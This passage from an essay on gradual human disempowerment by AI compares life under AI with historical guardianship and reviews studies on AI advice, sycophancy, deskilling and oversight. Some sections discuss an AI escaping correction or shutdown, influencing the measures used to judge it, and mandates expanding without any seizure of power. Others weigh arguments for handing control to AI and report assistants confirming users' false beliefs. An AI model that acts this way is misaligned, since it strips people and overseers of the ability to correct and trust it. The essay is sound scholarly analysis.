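The British evidence mostly supports Barnett. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses the official records of what hereditary peers left when they died. Peers' wealth did not fall in the late nineteenth century, even during the farming depression. It fell seriously only from the Second World War. It began to recover in the 1980s and returned to Victorian levels, adjusted for inflation. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) dates the start of the decline somewhat earlier, to just after the First World War. It finds that peers' wealth tracked that of other rich people, so industrial growth is unlikely to have impoverished them. These records leave out much of the land that families held in trust, and they don't measure happiness.

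Britain is a favourable case, though. Commenters on Millidge's essay mentioned the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty, both of which lost power in revolutions.

British aristocrats also kept a great deal of say in what happened to them. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, so they could influence the terms of their decline. Afterwards they could still vote, go to court and take up a profession. In Bales's terms, they lost much of their power over other people but kept most of their power to live as they wished. Their history is good evidence that people can lose a privileged position without much harm, but poor evidence about people who end up with no vote and no useful work.

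Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer in trade if AI systems did everything better. Barnett answered that people could live off their property, as retirees do, under laws that protected it. He noted that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet few people fear that it will rob them. Turner doubted that laws could bind AI systems much more capable than people. He also expected those systems to earn better returns than people and eventually own everything.

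The Osage legally owned their oil income, which gave them what Barnett proposes. But courts put guardians in charge of the money, so the security of their ownership depended on the courts' honesty.

### Handing control to something better

Barnett also questions whether human control should be the goal. He argues that AI systems may have interests that count morally, and that a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth having even if people had relatively little power in it.

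*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people might be much better off governed by an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably acts in their interests, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a serious mistake.

This is essentially Plato's case for guardians, with AI systems as the wise rulers. The historical record can't refute it, because no past guardian was known to be both competent and reliably well-meaning. But the record suggests how even a well-meaning ruler could go wrong. An AI that gave people whatever they currently said they wanted could repeat the mistake of leaving contented residents in Pennhurst.

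Duvenaud argues that people should keep control and then decide for themselves what kind of future to create. They could later choose to let AI systems make most decisions. Handing over control in a way that people could reverse would be more like taking a doctor's advice than living under a guardian.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes that everyone would lose power. If AI were well aligned, its owners and the leaders of the most powerful countries should be able to keep control of it. The paper estimates that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But it accepts that states could lose their reason to serve ordinary citizens, who would have no say under either AI systems or a few dozen people. The history of oil monarchies and colonial governments would be a closer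 guide to rule by a few people than to rule by AI.

### Abundance and purpose

Leaders of AI companies have made very optimistic forecasts of what AI could provide. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on "radical abundance" and Elon Musk predicting that everyone will be able to have "whatever goods and services they want". She also cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic for the idea that all of humanity could live better than people in the richest countries do now.

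Stevenson takes the possibility of abundance seriously but has two fears about it. The first is that most people might wait a long time for their share. In Britain, wages barely rose for decades during the early industrial revolution, although output per person was growing. The second is that people might lose their sense of purpose even if they got a fair share.

Her evidence suggests that money would help more with satisfaction than with purpose. Life satisfaction rises with income in every country, with no clear ceiling, but each doubling of income adds about the same amount, so each extra dollar adds less. If the pattern in Helliwell and colleagues' models held at much higher incomes, a tenfold rise in income would add roughly 0.7 points to a country's average life evaluation. A fall of about 45 percentage points in the share of people satisfied with their freedom would cancel that gain.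 These are correlations, and nobody knows whether they would hold in such a different world, but they suggest that even enormous wealth might not make up for a severe loss of personal choice.

Feeling that life has meaning is much less closely tied to income. In Japanese government surveys, richer people reported only slightly more *ikigai*, a sense of having something to live for. Volunteering and taking part in community life mattered much more.

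Stevenson finds a precedent in the spread of washing machines and vacuum cleaners in the twentieth century. The machines could have freed women from much of their work, but at first people came to expect cleaner homes and more elaborate meals. American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt that this work no longer had much point, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963.

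Many of these women found a new role in paid work, and the share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. That option might not exist if AI did most jobs. Stevenson hopes people would then give more recognition to unpaid roles, such as parent, neighbour, coach and volunteer. The Rohingya trial offers some support for this, because work seems to have helped the refugees by making them feel valuable to others, which people can feel without a wage. Feeling valuable would be harder if everyone knew that a machine could do the same thing better, although a child may still want her father at the match even if a machine could coach the team better.

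## How AI differs from earlier guardians, and what could preserve people's say

Every guardian in the historical record was a person or group of people. AI systems would differ from them in at least six ways, some of which make the record too gloomy a guide to life under AI and others too hopeful.

### Soldiers, clerks and revolts

Past rulers could not govern alone. Sultan Qaboos needed an army to defeat the Dhofar rebels, and Kuwait depends on migrant workers, who outnumber its citizens. A ruler who relies on soldiers and clerks has to keep at least those people content, and any of them may refuse an order. Automating armies and offices would remove this restraint and make people less safe. But the restraint was often weak, and human staff did much of the harm. AI would also replace people like the guardians who robbed the Osage and the Gauteng officials who sent patients to unprepared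 charities.

Some subjects could also revolt or leave. Oman's government probably built schools partly because it feared revolt, and Tokelauans could move to New Zealand. People would be in a weaker position if AI surveillance made revolt hopeless, or if a single AI-run government covered the whole world and left them nowhere to go. They could still leave if there were several AI-run states that differed from each other and accepted newcomers. Cheap housing and good automatic translation might make moving easier than it is now.

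### Ignorance, ill will and foreign culture

Many past guardians were dishonest, careless or simply wrong. A well-aligned AI would not steal from the people in its care or lose their records, and it would probably have noticed that some of the Gauteng charities had no premises. This is the strongest point in AI's favour, because it would prevent a large share of the kind of harm in the record, though not all of it. Danish planners meant to improve living standards, yet doctors fitted Greenlandic women with contraceptive coils without asking them. Ely found residents of Pullman afraid to criticise the company in a prosperous year. The advantage also depends on solving alignment, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

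Colonial guardians usually also imposed a foreign language and customs. An AI could instead teach children in Greenlandic and adapt to local habits at almost no cost. This difference also favours AI, but a few companies decide how the leading systems behave, so people worldwide may end up consulting advisers with much the same outlook. That influence would be far milder than banning a language, but harder to notice.

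### Everyone in the same position, perhaps permanently

Most people who lived on what others provided had neighbours who worked for a living or governed themselves. If AI put everyone in the same position, some of the harm should shrink. Unemployed Germans became more satisfied once nobody expected them to work, and many islanders resent being poorer than their fellow citizens overseas.

But outsiders also helped to end bad arrangements. A federal judge intervened at Pennhurst, and the Osage council asked the federal government to investigate the murders. Pennhurst residents often discovered that they preferred another home only after living in one. If everyone had the same guardian, people would have nobody else to appeal to and no other way of life to compare with their own. Sharing the same position would therefore probably make people feel better but leave them less safe.

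Many past arrangements also ended. A court made Pullman's company sell its housing, and Greenlanders gained home rule. An AI order might never end. That would be good if it ruled well, because it would avoid the succession struggles that Dahl expected to ruin human guardians. But a permanent guardian has to be far more reliable than a temporary one. The guardian in the earlier example, with a 0.1% annual risk of turning neglectful, would be fairly safe over a century but would have a 63% chance of turning neglectful within a thousand years. Keeping the risk over a thousand years to 10% would require an annual risk of about 0.01%. If nobody could remove the guardian, the neglect might also be permanent.

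### Authority that people cannot follow

One response is to give a very capable AI only limited authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a system far more capable than any human institution that tries to do a narrow job faithfully, such as checking that states keep their treaties. Human institutions can override it and must regularly renew its mandate.

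Rost judges the arrangement by six tests:

- whether its authority is legitimate
- whether anyone can hold it to account
- whether people can correct it or shut it down
- whether it avoids dominating people
- whether it keeps to its assigned area
- whether the wider system would survive its failure

Rost concludes that it fails four of them in ways that technical progress alone would not fix. Better institutions might solve two of these problems. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate, and several AI systems could check one another so that one failure did not cause the whole system to fail. But he thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, would need new political theory.

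AI decisions would raise a problem of legitimacy because citizens could not assess the reasons for them. If a system is merely opaque, researchers may learn to read its workings. Rost is more worried about reasoning that no human could follow even if all of it were disclosed. By contrast, a diligent citizen can follow a 200-page court judgment, even if it is difficult to read.

Checks that normally back each other up could also fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. But these checks all depend on someone being able to tell whether the bank is doing a good job. If nobody can tell this about an AI, hearings and the power to dismiss it both lose much of their value.

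People could instead judge an AI by its results, as patients often judge doctors. Rost considers this the most promising basis for an AI's authority. But a very powerful AI would change the world so much that nobody could easily tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it.

An AI's mandate might also grow without any seizure of power. Legislators could put it in charge of a second area because it had done well in the first, or let it exceed its limits in an emergency and approve this afterwards. Voters might well welcome such transfers, since many Kuwaitis were tired of their parliament before the emir suspended it.

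The historical record suggests that Rost puts too much weight on understanding. Osage people could understand what a thieving guardian was doing and still need a court's help to stop him. Understanding isn't always necessary either, because a patient who can't follow a specialist's reasoning can get a second opinion. People might similarly ask a rival AI to check the one in charge, a possibility that Rost mostly sets aside. His standard is also very strict, since he would reject a proposal for failing any one of his six tests but accepts that existing institutions don't pass them all perfectly.

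### What people already hand over to AI

Nobody yet lives under an AI guardian, but many people already ask AI assistants what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and Duvenaud is also an author.

They count people as disempowered if their beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions no longer match their values. This differs from losing a say, because someone who lost the vote but still saw the situation clearly would not count. Neither would someone who forgot how to navigate by the stars.

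An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to cause these harms. The most common severe risk was distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief that government agents were following them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it.

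Severe cases are so rare that the model could have produced the entire figure for severe reality distortion by wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,300. But the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed people who came to rely on Claude gradually over many weeks.

Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Training models to maximise approval might therefore make the problem worse. The model that Anthropic used to score answers in training did not clearly encourage or discourage such behaviour.

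*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 British adults. Participants were randomly assigned either to discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes or to chat with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

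People who received the advice ended up no better off than people who chatted about hobbies. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with users lifted their mood for a while but brought no lasting benefit. Neither result shows that people defer to AI more than they would to a friend, because Luettgau and colleagues had no group that took advice from a human.

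People also keep a good deal of control. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers analyse its usage data, and a Stanford team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In over half, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. But in nearly three quarters, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude produced instead of copying it.

### Skills that people stop practising

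People may need to keep their skills to check an AI's work or manage without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In two, participants practised fraction problems either alone or with an AI that already had the answers. The AI group then lost access without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

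In one experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with an AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The next experiment based exclusions on a test before the practice instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more of the final problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

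The table divides participants in the second of these experiments by how they said they had used the AI.

| | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 77% | 7% |
| AI used mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| AI used for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| AI available but not used | 89% | 7% |

The people who ignored the AI did much better than those who never had one. An unused AI can hardly have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Similar differences could explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that only answers are harmful.

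Other studies suggest that the way people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most of them, but not among those linked to elite contests that ban AI. Knowing they will have to perform without AI may encourage people to learn from it instead of relying on it, though elite contests also attract unusually dedicated people.

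Evidence from hospitals is mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to spot growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study had no comparison group, so other changes could explain the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar tool. Experienced doctors found sizeable growths in 28.3% of examinations before using it and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. But the results are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. The less experienced doctors showed no decline,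 but they were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

### Help that leaves the decision with the person

Supported decision-making for disabled adults offers a model for AI assistants, which could explain the options and leave the choice to the user. Some evidence suggests that users would still exercise judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with an AI adviser became more confident, but also less accurate because the advice was usually wrong. When they could earn money for being right, they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. They seem to have still been able to judge the advice, but often did not bother.

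Leaving decisions with people can also make them worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Few patients would want a less accurate diagnosis so that a human could make it. Dahl's distinction between advice and control suggests it would be better for an AI to make the diagnosis and the patient to decide whether to have the treatment.

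The assistant would still have a lot of influence over that decision, as a forceful human helper can. Companies may also have little reason to offer this kind of help if users give higher ratings to an assistant that simply tells them what to do.

### Dividends, local government and exit

The historical record supports giving people money rather than deciding for them what they need. The Cherokee dividend and the German cash trial had good results, while birthweights fell when Australia controlled how Aboriginal families spent their benefits. A cash dividend from AI would protect people's personal choice, but it would give them no collective say, and a government could stop paying it. Legal ownership of the income would be safer if the courts were honest.

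One advantage of services in kind is that they protect people against rising prices. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, a fixed sum of money might no longer pay for a home, but someone guaranteed a home would still have one. A mixture of cash and a few guaranteed essentials may therefore be safer than cash alone.

Local self-government also has a fairly good record, including lower youth suicide rates in self-governing First Nations bands in Canada and better timber prices under tribal management. Rost separates two reasons for local self-government. One is that local bodies should do whatever they can do effectively, and the other is that communities value governing themselves even when someone else could do it better. A highly capable AI would undermine the first reason, because it could outperform a town council at nearly everything. Councils would then survive only if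 people valued self-government for its own sake.

Norfolk Islanders voted to keep self-rule despite their government's debts, but Australia abolished it anyway. Local government would therefore need legal protection that a more capable authority could not remove whenever it had a better plan. A right to leave would also help, but only if other places accepted newcomers and were really different.

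### Roles in which somebody needs you

The Rohingya refugees benefited from simple work that they believed others needed. Governments could reserve some roles for people, such as juror, carer or the official who approves decisions. But an official who can't assess the decisions they approve is in much the same position as a Kuwaiti employee whose absence nobody notices.

For now, people who work with AI still have meaningful work to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 programming sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise got more work out of each instruction. In a separate survey, Anthropic (2026) found that the people who handed over the most work to AI were the most optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security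 and sense of meaning. They may be right, but people who expect to gain from AI are also more likely to hand work over to it.

It is unclear how long people will keep the planning role, since AI could learn to plan as well. Roles that depend on a particular relationship look more durable. For example, a friend's visit matters partly because of who is visiting.

### Goals that users set

Some researchers want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that this could become paternalistic. They argue that users and communities should choose the goals. One person might want an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might ask it to hold them to a long-term plan. They call this "consented guidance", as opposed to goals that someone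 else defines or enforces.

Australia's income management supports the distinction, since volunteers tended to like the scheme better than people who had no choice. But stated goals are not always a good guide. Many residents who were content at Pennhurst changed their minds after they moved, so users need chances to try alternatives and revise their goals. An AI could also shape the goals it then satisfies. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that satisfying a want someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed themselves.

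OpenAI has partly adopted these ideas. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company names human agency among the values its models should follow. The Model Spec publicly describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so users and critics can hold the company to it. But OpenAI can rewrite the document. Although users can switch to a competitor, they are in some ways like the subjects of Mill's despot, who enjoy freedoms that he can take back.

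### Measuring a loss of influence

People are more likely to resist a gradual loss of influence if they can see it happening. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that usage data show people applying skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper says that current data could easily miss AI eroding learning across society, but it does not claim that this is already happening.

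Collective say is even harder to measure, and none of these studies attempts it. A government that used AI could publish how often officials, courts and voters rejected the AI's recommendations and what happened next. Few rejections might only mean the advice was good. It would be more worrying if people kept rejecting recommendations and the outcome hardly changed.

### Whether a vote would still mean anything

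All of these proposals could leave people with jobs and votes that change nothing. If AI systems wrote the laws, ran the economy and drew up every option on the ballot, an elected council might only choose between plans it did not understand. Rost expects democratic approval to become a formality once people can't effectively challenge what the AI does.

This objection is very damaging if the point of a vote is to protect people, because a vote that can't stop a neglectful guardian offers no protection and may make people feel safer than they are. The objection matters much less for personal choice, since a care home resident who decides when to get up has made a real decision no matter who runs the power grid.

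Even a collective say doesn't require understanding everything. Voters today know little about monetary policy, but they can remove a government after a few bad years. Dismissing a ruler takes much less knowledge than directing one, and in the earlier example dismissal prevented most of the expected years of neglect. For this to work under AI, people would have to recognise neglect when they experienced it, have another system to turn to, and be sure that the old one would give up control.
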